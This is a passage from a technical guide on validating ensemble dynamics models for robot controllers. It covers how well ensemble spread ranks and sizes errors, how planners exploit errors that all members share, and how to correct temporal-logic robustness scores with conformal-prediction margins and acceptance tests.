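Spearman's rank correlation ranks the cases by spread and again by error, then correlates the two sets of ranks. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, as in the four runs above, and 0 means they are unrelated. Pearson's correlation uses the values instead of the ranks, so it also depends on whether error rises in proportion to spread, and a few very large errors can dominate it.

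Coverage shows whether the ensemble's spread is the right size for its errors. One-sigma coverage is the share of real outcomes that lie within one standard deviation of the mean prediction, and two-sigma coverage is the share within two. If the errors are normally distributed and the spread is the right size, the two coverages are 68% and 95%. In the four runs above, one-sigma coverage is zero.

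The error-to-spread ratio is the mean absolute error divided by the mean spread. Its ideal value is 0.80, not 1, because zero-mean normal errors have an average absolute value of √(2/π) standard deviations. Singh also uses a factor k, the multiple of the spread that contains 68% of the errors. If k is 5, the spread is five times too small.

Even an ideal ensemble has one-sigma coverage below 68% when it has few members. If five members and the real outcome were all drawn from the same normal distribution, coverage would be 54% if the program divides by five to compute the variance, and 59% if it divides by four. With three members, coverage would be 45% when dividing by three and 52% when dividing by two.

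### Running the check

1. Set aside whole runs before training, and cut them into stretches that do not overlap and are as long as the formula requires.
2. From the start of each stretch, roll out every member separately under the actions that the controller really took.
3. At each of several horizons, record the mean prediction, the spread and the real value of every variable in the formula.
4. Compute the rank correlation, the coverage and the error-to-spread ratio for each horizon separately.
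5. Score the members' rollouts and the real run with the formula, and compare those scores too.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, also recommends tracking coverage and disagreement as the rollout gets longer, because one-step averages do not show how they change. It warns that a model can have good coverage overall but poor coverage in rare, safety-critical cases. For the cart, an engineer should therefore compute coverage separately for the stretches that go past 4.5 metres.

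The sample size is the number of independent stretches of trajectory, not the number of predicted states. Forty consecutive errors from one run are closely related, so counting them as forty separate pieces of evidence makes the result look far more certain than it is. Singh tested whether disagreement ranks error better than the step count does. Four held-out trajectories were too few to tell, but twenty were enough to show that it does.

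Testing on the training data also understates error relative to spread at long horizons. For models that Singh trained, the error-to-spread ratio over 100 steps was about a third lower on training episodes than on held-out ones. At one step there was no clear difference.

### Good ranking and bad size on a four-legged robot

The most detailed check is Singh's test of the four-legged robot model described earlier, whose five members are small heads on shared layers. The model's developers penalize disagreement among the members when training a policy. Singh used the released model and ten 20-second episodes, which yield 20 separate trajectories of 400 steps.

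Disagreement ranked error well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and total error over 100 steps. Part of this could be because both tend to grow during a rollout, but disagreement ranked error better than the step number did at every horizon of eight steps or more. It also did better than the size of the model's predicted change in state, which also needs no ensemble. On 70 shorter stretches, the Pearson correlation with error was 0.68 for disagreement and 0.40 for the size of the predicted change.

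Disagreement was better at identifying which rollouts had high model error than which steps within a rollout did. Over 368 steps, the Pearson correlation between the rollouts' average disagreement and average error was 0.88. After removing differences between rollouts and between time steps, the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.42. The 0.88 correlation is more relevant to a planner, which mostly compares whole rollouts, although a planner's rollouts all start from the same state and these did not.

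The size of the spread was wrong at every horizon, and the shortfall grew:

| Steps | One-sigma coverage | Factor k | One-sigma coverage after rescaling | Two-sigma coverage after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 6–7 | 69% | 86% |
| 8 | 10% | 10–12 | 68% | 85% |
| 32 | 7% | 16–19 | 68% | 85% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 29–32 | 68% | 84% |
| 368 | 3.6% | 40–43 | 68% | 84% |

Each row covers all steps up to that horizon. For the rescaled columns, Singh fitted one factor per horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth, for each episode in turn. This corrected one-sigma coverage, but two-sigma coverage stayed about ten percentage points below the 95% target because very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. A planner that keeps two rescaled standard deviations from a limit would therefore underestimate its risk.

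A single factor for all horizons did not work. The factor that was right for one step gave only 26% coverage over 100 steps. Factors fitted to one model also did not work for another, so an engineer has to refit them after retraining.

Nobody recorded which data trained the released model, so its training data may have included these ten episodes. For models whose training data Singh controlled, rescaling was less reliable on unseen episodes. Pooled one-sigma coverage over 100 steps was 67%, but only 72 of 180 individual tests came within ten percentage points of the target. Coverage was too high in some episodes and too low in others, and these errors cancelled in the pooled figure.

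The study uses a single dataset from one robot with one gait on flat ground. It trained no policy, so it does not show how much the small spread would harm a controller. Every recorded action came from one existing policy, so the data contain no outcomes for actions that a planner may consider but this policy would never take.

### Ranking under unfamiliar actions

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already compared six uncertainty measures under two kinds of unfamiliar action. They trained ensembles on recorded data from two simulated robots and first tested them on data that other policies had collected. They then trained policies inside the models with no penalty for uncertainty, selected those whose returns the models overestimated most, and replayed each predicted step in the true simulator. The table gives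 Spearman correlations with the squared error for four of the measures:

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise any member predicts | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
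| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The ensemble standard deviation, which here combines the members' predicted noise with the spread of their means, was the best or joint best measure in every column. Its ranking of the errors stayed as accurate on one robot but became much less accurate on the other. The Pearson correlations for the exploiting policies were lower, at 0.52 and 0.55, so the standard deviation was again a better guide to the order of the errors than to their size. Each replayed step started from the model's predicted state, so these results cover one-step errors and not the error that builds up over a rollout.

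Because the errors came in spikes, Lu and colleagues also tested how well each measure detects the largest tenth of them. A randomly chosen large error had a higher ensemble standard deviation than a randomly chosen smaller one 90% of the time. The standard deviation was worse at detecting distance from the training data, partly because the models predicted some distant states well. The models can therefore agree and be accurate in places where a simple distance check would reject the plan.

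Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a much sharper drop using five models that predict features of camera images of a simulated running robot. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when they were random. Another experiment varied the starting situations and the actions separately, and the ranking got worse as either moved away from the policy's usual behaviour. If disagreement ranks error only for familiar actions, a sampling planner can't use it to detect model error in many of the plans it considers, because its first candidates are partly random.

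Two other families of models did better than this on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar situations and actions, with rank correlations of 0.776 for three TD-MPC2 models and 0.417 for three LeWorldModels. Combining disagreement with distance from the training data had helped slightly with the original five models, but it slightly reduced these correlations, to 0.756 and 0.388. Disagreement alone is therefore the better default, though Vakalis tested this on only one task.

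### When predicates depend on a latent state

The models in that study predict a latent state, a list of numbers that a network extracts from camera images. Checking a predicate such as "the speed is at least 2 m/s" therefore requires a decoder, which estimates the speed from the latent state. The decoder may work perfectly on real images and still give the wrong speed in a rollout because the dynamics model predicts the wrong latent state.

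Vakalis tested the decoder and the dynamics separately. For three LeWorldModel networks, a simple decoder could estimate the robot's speed from real images and detect how different actions changed it. But the networks' predictions of these changes five steps ahead were less accurate than predicting no change. Measuring only the total error in the latent state would have missed this problem, because the predicted change in the latent state as a whole pointed in nearly the right direction. The part of that change that determined speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

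The failure was sometimes less severe. The five models with the 0.678 correlation underestimated the effects of actions instead, and on a second task only one of three LeWorldModel networks did worse than predicting no effect. But in every case that passed the preliminary checks, predicting outcomes was reliably less accurate than decoding the real ones.

The correlation of 0.678 was measured against error in the latent features, so it does not establish that disagreement is higher when the error in speed is larger. An engineer with latent models should decode every member's rollout into the quantity the predicate uses, and measure both spread and error there. The evidence covers one quantity per task over five steps and includes no test of a planner.

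### Why the members can be wrong together

Each member's error is the sum c + d_m, where c is shared by all members and d_m is specific to member m. The spread of the predictions depends only on the d_m, because c shifts every prediction by the same amount, however large it is.

**Shared data.** Ensemble members trained on one log all lack data for the same situations, such as the track beyond 4.5 metres. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, distinguish variation that comes from having one dataset rather than another from variation that comes from randomness in training. Ensembles whose members differ only in their starting weights and data order capture only the variation from training. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that training appears to contribute more of the variation than the dataset does, which would explain why such ensembles work well. The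 comparison of bootstrapped networks described earlier found that the dataset contributed more when it was as small as forty runs of the cart.

The strongest evidence that shared data need not matter much comes from image classification. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks and compared their disagreement rate with their error rate. The error rate was 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate when the networks trained on separate data, and typically 1 to 1.3 times when they trained on the same data. They proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is well calibrated, but an engineer still has to check that this condition holds for a dynamics model. The rates also failed to match for some pairs when the test images were of a different kind from the training images.

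**Shared layers and accumulated error.** Singh measured these two causes together. Because the released robot model feeds the average prediction back into every member, its spread at step 100 is only the disagreement about a single step from a common state. Rolling each member forward on its own predictions lets their differences build up. The table shows one-sigma coverage over 100 steps:

| Ensemble of five | Trajectories | Average fed back | Members rolled separately |
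|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, shared layers | 20, possibly training data | 4.6% | 33% |
| Retrained models, shared layers | 4, held out | 8% | 46% |
| Independently trained networks | 4, held out | 15% | 60% |

Independent networks did better than members with shared layers under both ways of rolling forward. When the average prediction was fed back, the independent networks had 1.65 times the spread and made smaller errors. They also had more parameters in total and saw the data in different orders, so sharing layers may not explain the whole difference. When each member was rolled out separately, coverage on the larger set of 20 held-out trajectories was 48% for three independent networks and 42% for five members with shared layers.

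The 60% and 48% are close to what ideal ensembles of five and three members, respectively, would achieve. This is encouraging for the design recommended here, which uses separate networks and keeps the same member throughout each rollout. But the 60% comes from four trajectories, and at one step the independent networks' squared error was still 2.6 times what their spread implied.

In latent models, disagreement can even fall as error accumulates. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied a widely used recurrent latent model on four simulated tasks, using five extra networks to measure disagreement along 50-step rollouts. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high and quickly fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in the robot's body position kept growing. The rollouts seemed to drift towards states common in training, where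 the networks agree. The model also overestimated rewards.

For comparison, Berger and colleagues examined an ensemble that predicts physical quantities directly. Its rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable, and its disagreement rose with its error. They describe this part of the evidence as qualitative, but it is a reason to prefer physical states where sensors can measure them. The study also used its five extra networks to assess a single rollout instead of having each produce its own, so it does not test members that keep their own latent trajectories.

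**Errors no member can represent.** If the cart's brakes weaken as they heat up and no member receives brake temperature as an input, every member learns roughly the same average braking strength. Additional networks of the same kind will learn it too. On a test function by Jiménez and colleagues, an ensemble missed a rapid oscillation even though the data there had almost no noise. The spread between members stayed low, and their predicted noise rose to account for the error. High predicted noise in a system that an engineer knows has little noise can therefore indicate a shared mistake.

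*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports a similar case in particle physics, where an ensemble did not remove a bias but a more expressive network reduced it significantly. The corresponding test for a dynamics model is to train a larger network, or one with an additional input, and check whether its held-out error is lower than every existing ensemble member's.

### How the planner finds shared errors

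A planner can find such errors even if they are rare among recorded runs, because it searches for high predicted scores and an error shared by all members can produce one. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for a single latent model that guides a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. They optimised action sequences by gradient descent and executed them from the same simulator state. Over the first 10 steps of optimisation, the real distance from the goal, measured in the latent space, fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, but the predicted distance had continued to fall, and the gap between the two had grown from 8.6 to 16.7.

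They then compared candidate actions from three sources. This table gives the correlation between predicted and real distance from the goal, which measures how well the model ranks plans, not how well ensemble spread ranks errors.

| Source of the actions | Rank correlation | Average real minus predicted distance | Real distance for the selected plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient optimisation | −0.03 | 17.4 | 24.3 |
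| Recorded runs from similar states | 0.41 | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| A network trained to propose actions for a given goal | 0.28 | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The model could rank recorded actions but could not rank optimised ones at all. Recorded actions still gave the worst results, because nobody had chosen them for the current goal. The best results came from proposals that resembled the training data and were directed at the goal. *Back on Track* (2026) similarly samples actions near those of an existing policy, and reports that this reduces but does not eliminate the exploitation of model errors.

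An ensemble protects against this only to the extent that its members' errors differ. In the earlier example of 1,000 pushes that would all score the same on the real cart, suppose the error that all members share on each push has a standard deviation of 0.3, each member's own error has a standard deviation of 0.05, and all these errors are independent and normally distributed. A planner with one model would overestimate the score of its chosen push by 0.99 on average. With five members, maximising the average score reduces this to 0.97, and maximising the worst score reduces it to 0.92. The typical spread of the members' scores for the chosen push is still only 0.05, so the ensemble's output does not reveal the overestimate.

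Held-out runs with recorded actions cannot detect this kind of error, so the check should include plans that the planner produced. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) describes a test for simulators that restores one state exactly, runs several action sequences from it and compares their real outcomes with the predicted ones. This shows whether the model correctly predicts the differences between plans. A planner needs those predictions to be correct, and a low average error on recorded runs does not ensure that they are. On a real machine, an engineer can approximate the test by starting each run from nearly the same state and keeping the machine well within its safe limits.

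### What a small spread does to the robustness score

Suppose five members predict that the cart will peak at 5.63, 5.67, 5.70, 5.73 and 5.77 metres. The mean prediction is 0.3 metres short of the 6-metre limit, and the spread is about 0.05 metres, so the margin looks like six standard deviations. The next table shows how this changes if the spread is too small, assuming that the errors are normally distributed around zero:

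| Spread too small by a factor of | Standard deviation of the real error | Margin in real standard deviations | Probability of overrunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 m | 6 | One in a billion |
| 3 | 0.15 m | 2 | 2.3% |
| 31 | 1.55 m | 0.2 | 42% |

Singh measured the factor of 31 over 100 steps on the released robot model, with the average prediction fed back. Rolling out the ensemble members separately would lower the error-to-spread ratio from 33 to about 2.4, three times the ideal value, which corresponds to the middle row. If very large errors were also as common as they were on the robot after rescaling, the probability in that row would be about 8% instead of 2.3%. Neither factor necessarily applies to a cart, but they differ enough that the apparent six standard deviations mean little until someone has checked the spread.

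Using the worst member's score does not solve the problem. Here it lowers the score only from 0.30 to 0.23, because the most pessimistic prediction is 0.07 metres above the mean. Even with 100 members, the lowest score would on average be only about 0.13 metres below the mean, which is far too small a margin if the real error has a standard deviation of 1.55 metres.

A mathematical bound connects errors in the state to errors in the score. If no predicate's margin changes by more than L for each unit of change in the state, then for a real trajectory s and a predicted trajectory ŝ,

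|ρ(φ, s, 0) − ρ(φ, ŝ, 0)| ≤ L × the maximum over t of |s(t) − ŝ(t)|.

*Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures* (2023) and *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) prove results of this kind by induction on the structure of the formula. The important step, also given in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026), is that a minimum or maximum never changes by more than the largest change in any of its arguments. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) uses the same reasoning to show that one system's robustness is at least another's minus the trajectory error between them.

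The bound depends on the largest error at any time, so the average error can be a poor guide. Suppose the cart's predicted positions are 0, 1.5, 3, 4.6 and 5.2 metres, with a robustness of 0.8, and consider two possible real runs:

| Real positions (m) | Average position error (m) | Real robustness | Error in robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1.9, 3.4, 4.9, 5.2 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0, 1.5, 3, 4.6, 6.1 | 0.18 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

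The run with the smaller average error violates the formula, while the other scores exactly as predicted. Rescaling the predicates can also make the robustness error larger than the largest position error. For example, dividing the position margins by a tolerable deviation of 0.5 metres makes L equal to 2 and raises the second run's robustness error to 1.8. In one experiment in *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), noise in a single model variable made a simulated agent fail in 43 of 240 episodes, usually by walking into a hazard, and the total prediction error did not indicate which episodes would fail.

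The spread of the members' scores can also mislead, because different predictions can produce the same score. Two members that predict peaks of 4.7 and 5.3 metres both give the cart a score of 0.7, since the first peak is 0.7 metres above the 4-metre mark and the second is 0.7 metres below the limit. The predicted positions still differ by 0.6 metres, so an engineer should examine the spread of the states as well as the scores.

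The most direct check on worst-member robustness is to count how often a held-out run scores lower than every member predicted. If the real system behaves like one more member, an ensemble of five should give the one-in-six rate derived earlier, or about three in 20 independent runs. Seven or more would then occur by chance less than 4% of the time, and would suggest that the members share errors that their spread does not reveal.

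## Correcting the margin and testing the controller

If held-out runs keep scoring lower than the ensemble members predicted, an engineer can correct either the models' predicted distributions or the robustness score itself. Correcting the score is usually better for an STL planner, because it adjusts the number the planner relies on and can take as few as 19 runs.

### Recalibrating the models

Recalibration of learned dynamics goes back to Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A probabilistic model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. To test this, they find the percentile at which each real next state falls in the predicted distribution. In a calibrated model, 10% of the real states fall below the 10th percentile, half fall below the 50th, and so on. If 25% of the cart's real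 positions fall below the predicted 10th percentile, a small fitted function maps 10% to 25%, and the planner treats the predicted 10th percentile as the 25th. The method refits this function after every round of training, on transitions the model has not trained on.

Malik and colleagues tested the method on stock orders for the 100 best-selling products of a supermarket chain. The uncalibrated model led the planner to order too little. Recalibration reduced unmet demand from 5.4% to 2.8% of the units shipped and raised waste from 1.0% to 2.2%, so their total fell from 20,506 to 16,793 units. They also recalibrated a variant of PETS on three simulated control tasks. The recalibrated version did at least as well as the original on all three, and on a running robot it needed half as many samples as the previous leading method.

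This recalibration has limits for an STL planner. It corrects each state variable separately and one step at a time, whereas robustness depends on the whole trajectory. The tested variant also merges the members into one distribution at every step, so the planner cannot score each member's trajectory separately. Calibration alone does not make a model useful, because a model can be calibrated while always predicting the same broad average distribution. Malik and colleagues also point out that an uncalibrated model may already rank the actions correctly, in which case recalibration would not change the plan.

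### Correcting the robustness score

Split conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the next one, without assuming a shape for their distribution. "Split" means the runs used for calibration are separate from those used for training. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) applied it to the robustness predicted by a single model. The same derivation works for an ensemble's worst-member score.

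For each of n real calibration runs, let r̂ᵢ be the worst-member robustness predicted at the start and ρᵢ the robustness that the run achieved. Their difference is

Dᵢ = r̂ᵢ − ρᵢ,

which is positive when the prediction was too optimistic. Now consider one more run, with difference D. If all n + 1 runs are interchangeable, D is equally likely to take any place when the differences are sorted. The probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration difference is therefore at least k/(n + 1). To make this at least 1 − δ, choose

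k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call the k-th smallest difference C. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new run achieves a robustness of at least r̂ − C, so the planner should require a predicted score above C.

| Calibration runs | Difference to use for 90% | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18th smallest | 19th smallest | Too few runs |
| 39 | 36th smallest | 38th smallest | Too few runs |
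| 99 | 90th smallest | 95th smallest | 99th smallest |

Nineteen runs are the minimum for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, k exceeds n and the required margin is infinite.

Suppose the three largest differences in 39 runs of the cart are 0.24, 0.27 and 0.35 metres. For δ = 5%, C is the 38th smallest difference, 0.27 metres. Plan B from the earlier example has a worst-member score of 0.30, so it passes by 0.03 metres. If C were 1 or more, no plan could pass, because the cart's formula cannot score above 1.

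C can also be negative if the worst member is usually too pessimistic. The rule would then accept some plans that violate the formula under one member. An engineer who does not fully trust the calibration runs can set C to zero instead.

If the planner maximises r̂, subtracting C from every candidate's score does not change which plan it chooses. The correction can instead vary between plans if it is scaled by the spread of the ensemble members. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, suggest dividing each difference by a prediction of its size before sorting. The ensemble's spread is a natural choice for this prediction, since Singh found that it ranks errors well even when it is far too small. If the resulting factor is 1.5, a plan with a score of 0.40 and a spread of 0.20 has a corrected score of 0.40 −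 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. A plan with a score of 0.35 and a spread of 0.05 has a corrected score of 0.275, so the planner would now choose it over the first. The spread should be computed from the predicted states, since the spread of the scores can be misleadingly small.

### What the 95% refers to

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so the true coverage for a particular set can fall below it. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) gives the distribution of the true coverage for a fixed calibration set. For 39 runs and δ = 5%, this is a beta distribution with parameters 38 and 2, so the true coverage is below 95% for 41% of calibration sets and below 90% for about 9% of them. Using the largest of 59 differences gives 95% confidence that the coverage is at least 95%, by the same calculation as the 59-run count for fixed plans.

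Coverage is also an average over situations. If 90% of the cart's runs stay on the level track and always meet the bound, half of the runs that reach the slope can miss the bound and overall coverage is still 95%. Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, address this by calibrating separately for each type of behaviour, such as turning left or going straight at a junction. For the cart, an engineer could use one margin for plans that any member predicts will pass 4.5 metres and another for the rest, but each group would then need its own 19 runs.

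Finally, the bound limits the share of all runs that pass the threshold and then violate the formula. If only one run in ten passes, a limit of 5% of all runs allows half of the passing runs to violate the formula. An engineer should therefore also report the violation rate among the runs that passed.

### Correcting the formula or the states

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues compare this direct correction with an indirect one, which bounds the error in the predicted state at each step. The indirect method draws a ball around each predicted state, takes the lowest margin of each predicate within the ball, and applies the formula to those margins. This shows which requirement might fail and when. But the error bounds must all hold at once, so the method divides δ by the number of steps. For δ = 5%, the minimum number of calibration runs rises from 19 to 79 for four steps, 799 for 40 and 3,999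 for 200.

They tested both methods on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above a minimum altitude for 200 steps, using 5,680 calibration runs. The direct bound held on 96 of 100 test runs. Every run that either method predicted to be safe met the requirement, but the indirect method gave lower scores. They also tested the direct method on two neural networks steering a simulated car, with only 200 calibration runs, too few for the indirect method. For a requirement to stay near the centre of the lane, the bound held on 95 of 100 runs with each network. For a requirement to recover quickly from deviations, it held on 98 runs with one network and 92 with the other.

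Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues reduce each run to a single number so that they don't have to divide δ. They divide the error at every step by a typical error for that step, taken from separate data, and keep the largest ratio. If the cart's typical errors over four seconds are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 metres and the calibrated ratio is 1.2, the balls have radii of 0.06, 0.12, 0.24 and 0.48 metres. Nineteen runs are again enough. They also apply this method to the margins of the predicates, which can be less conservative than applying it to the states.

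The direct correction suits an ensemble better because it uses the worst-member score as it is. A state correction needs a centre for each ball. The members' mean is a valid centre, but if the members predict passing an obstacle on different sides, the balls have to be large enough to reach both sides. The state correction is more useful for diagnosis, though.

### When calibration runs stop being representative

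Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration runs and the new run would not change their joint distribution. The runs can differ from one another, as long as nothing systematically distinguishes the new run from the calibration runs. A worn tyre, a heavier load or a different controller can break this assumption.

Calibrating on random actions makes the margin far too small. In the earlier example of 1,000 pushes, 95% of the errors in the predicted scores are below 0.49, so calibrating on randomly chosen pushes would give a margin of about 0.49. But for the push with the highest predicted score, the prediction is too high by 0.97 on average. The chance that its error is below 0.49 is 0.95 to the power of 1,000, which is practically zero. The calibration runs must therefore come from the planner, with the same search settings.

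A monitor that only reports r̂ − C does not change the plans, so its calibration runs remain representative. The studies of the F-16 and the car both concern monitors. Refusing to start a run when r̂ is too low also leaves the remaining runs unchanged. Imposing C as a constraint on the planner, however, can change the plans. If the planner minimizes energy among plans with a predicted score above 0.27, it will tend to choose plans that barely pass, whereas the calibration runs came from the highest-scoring plans available. The new plans may take the cart through different states, where the models have different errors. Switching to a fallback mid-run has a similar effect.

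*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this kind of circular dependence for robots among people. A new safety margin changes the robot's behaviour, the people react, and the data used to set the margin no longer apply.

The engineer can use new runs to test the assumption that runs are interchangeable. If it holds, with 39 calibration runs and δ = 5%, four or more misses in 20 new runs would happen only about 4% of the time. The engineer should also plot the differences against date, battery charge and starting position, because a trend would show that the assumption is false.

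### Remedies for a shift

If the shift is small and someone can bound it, a larger margin is enough. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues measure the shift by the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. For this distance, their formula reduces to using δ − ε in place of δ:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

With δ = 5%, a shift of 3% raises the minimum from 19 runs to 49, and a shift of 4% raises it to 99. With a shift of 5% or more, no finite margin works. One test, with δ = 20%, raised the standard deviation of the noise in simulated F-16 altitudes from 3 feet to 3.5 and set ε at 14.2%. The direct method reached 80% coverage only with the correction.

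The difficulty is knowing ε. They estimated it for a simulated robot arm whose starting positions had moved by a centimetre, by comparing 800 runs from before the change with 800 from after. This is reasonable for validating a method, but a team with 800 new runs could recalibrate on them instead.

Other methods deal with changes that the controller causes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset to the margin at each update, based on a bound on how much the error can grow when the controller changes. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a controller with acceptable risk and uses data from it to determine how far a new controller may depart from it. The guarantee covers the controller the method finally selects, but the method requires the probability of each action under both controllers. A planner that always outputs its best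 action has no spread of probabilities unless the engineer adds randomness.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews other approaches, including reweighting old runs, recalibrating repeatedly and adapting the margin during use. The table compares the main options.

| Remedy | What it requires | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate on new runs | At least 19 runs per change for δ = 5% | Using the new margin can change the controller again |
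| Allow for a bounded shift | A trustworthy bound on the shift | No finite margin if the bound reaches δ |
| Add an offset at each update | A bound on how much the error can grow | The bound may be unknown or very large |
| Reweight old runs | Relative probabilities under the old and new controllers | Cannot represent behaviour missing from the old runs |
| Stay near a safe controller | A safe controller and known action probabilities | May rule out much better plans |
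| Adapt the margin during use | Feedback on each outcome | Controls only the long-run average of misses |

For a machine that can make a few dozen runs, the simplest approach is to fix a provisional margin in advance. Suppose the first batch suggests a margin of 0.27 and the engineer sets the requirement at 0.35. The controller then makes 39 new runs with that requirement and its fallback in place. If the 38th smallest difference in the new batch is at most 0.35, the engineer can leave the controller as it is. Otherwise, the engineer raises the requirement and collects another batch. Repeating this until a batch passes makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the final version still needs a separate test.

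A replanning controller that checks the margin at every step also needs a stricter calibration. For each run, the engineer should calculate the difference between predicted and realised robustness at every decision and keep the largest. The resulting C covers all the decisions in a run at once.

### Two controllers with conformal guarantees

*Signal temporal logic control synthesis among uncontrollable dynamic agents with conformal prediction* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses planning for full STL formulas around other agents, such as people or vehicles, that do not react to the controller. The controller's own dynamics are known exactly, and the uncertainty comes from the other agents' motion, which a recurrent network predicts. Conformal prediction puts a region around each predicted position, and a mixed-integer program finds actions that satisfy the formula for every position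 inside the regions.

When the controller replans, it keeps the old regions. For each predicate and time, it may use whichever past or present region is least restrictive. An earlier plan therefore remains acceptable as new predictions arrive, provided that the agents stay inside all the regions. The calibration covers every pair of prediction time and target time, so the agents stay inside all the regions with probability at least 1 − δ.

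The method used 500 runs for training, 500 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, with a permitted failure rate of 15%. In one task, the controller heated a hall to keep it within 5 °C of two meeting rooms for an hour. In the other, a robot followed a leader at a limited distance, avoided obstacles and stopped in a target area.

| Task and objective | Replanning | Starts with a plan, of 1,000 | Runs with a plan at every step | Formula satisfied, of starts with a plan | Total computation per run |
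|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating, least control effort | No | 1,000 | – | 95.5% | 0.15 s |
| Heating, least control effort | Yes | 999 | 986 | 98.7% | 5.9 s |
| Heating, highest robustness | No | 927 | – | 100% | 1.8 s |
| Heating, highest robustness | Yes | 923 | 890 | 96.4% | 147 s |
| Robot, low effort and speed | No | 1,000 | – | 100% | 0.7 s |
| Robot, low effort and speed | Yes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 14.8 s |

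Every version stayed within the permitted failure rate. The satisfaction rates leave out starts without a plan, and counting those as failures lowers the 96.4% to 89%, still above the 85% target. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower success of replanning in that case to the solver's difficulty with a nonconvex problem.

Hsu and Tsukamoto cover the uncertainty that an ensemble is meant to represent, the error of a learned model of the controlled system. For each calibration trajectory, they record the largest difference at any time between the true and predicted rates of change of the state. The conformal bound q on this error then tightens the controller's safety or stability condition. For a safe set h(x) ≥ 0, the controller must choose an action u such that

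∇h(x)·f̂(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ q‖∇h(x)‖,

where f̂ is the learned model and γ is a positive constant. The term on the right is the most that an error of size q could reduce the rate of change of h. If the error stays below q throughout, a system that starts in the safe set remains there until the end of the run.

| Simulated system | Permitted failure | Duration | Error bound q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, stability | 10% | 5 s | 0.196 |
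| Cruise control, safe distance | 5% | 5 s | 0.102 |
| Car avoiding an obstacle | 10% | 10 s | 0.554 |
| Pole on a cart, stability | 5% | 5 s | 0.144 |

The corrected controllers met their conditions in all four examples, and versions without the correction did not. The pendulum and cruise-control tests used 30 starting states each, and the pole test used 100. The method handles "always stay safe" requirements but not general STL formulas. It also assumes that errors under the new controller are exchangeable with errors in the calibration data, although q affects which states the controller visits. The models were single regressions on chosen functions of the state.

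Neither study uses an ensemble for planning. Applying a conformal margin to worst-member STL robustness therefore combines parts that researchers have tested separately, so evidence that the combination works has to come from running the finished controller.

### Acceptance tests

1. Freeze the ensemble, the formula and its scaling, the margin, the solver settings and the fallback. Any later change requires new test runs.
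2. Choose the number of runs in advance, and draw their starting states and conditions from those expected in use. None of these runs may come from training or calibration.
3. Let the controller replan as it will in use, and score each complete run with the exact formula. Report the satisfaction rate with an interval. For example, 57 successes in 60 runs give a rate of 95%, with a 95% interval from 86% to 99%.
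4. Plot predicted against realised robustness, and count the runs that score below r̂ − C. Report failures separately for the runs that passed the threshold.
5. For each failed run, find the predicate and the time that set the final score. Three overruns of the 6-metre limit call for a different repair from three runs that stopped short of 4 metres.
6. Report runs outside the training region separately, such as those past 4.5 metres. Start just beyond its edge and keep an independent stop within reach.
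7. Trigger the fallback on purpose, from the fastest and least favourable states in which the controller could need it.

The satisfaction rate should include runs in which the controller finds no plan. Leaving them out would make a controller that rarely acts look reliable.

A failed test often points to a particular fault:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are large on the first step | Wrong units, or actions paired with the wrong states | Replay a training run through the same code |
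| Predictions are good for random actions but too optimistic for chosen plans | The search exploits errors that the members share | Compare the differences Dᵢ for both kinds of run |
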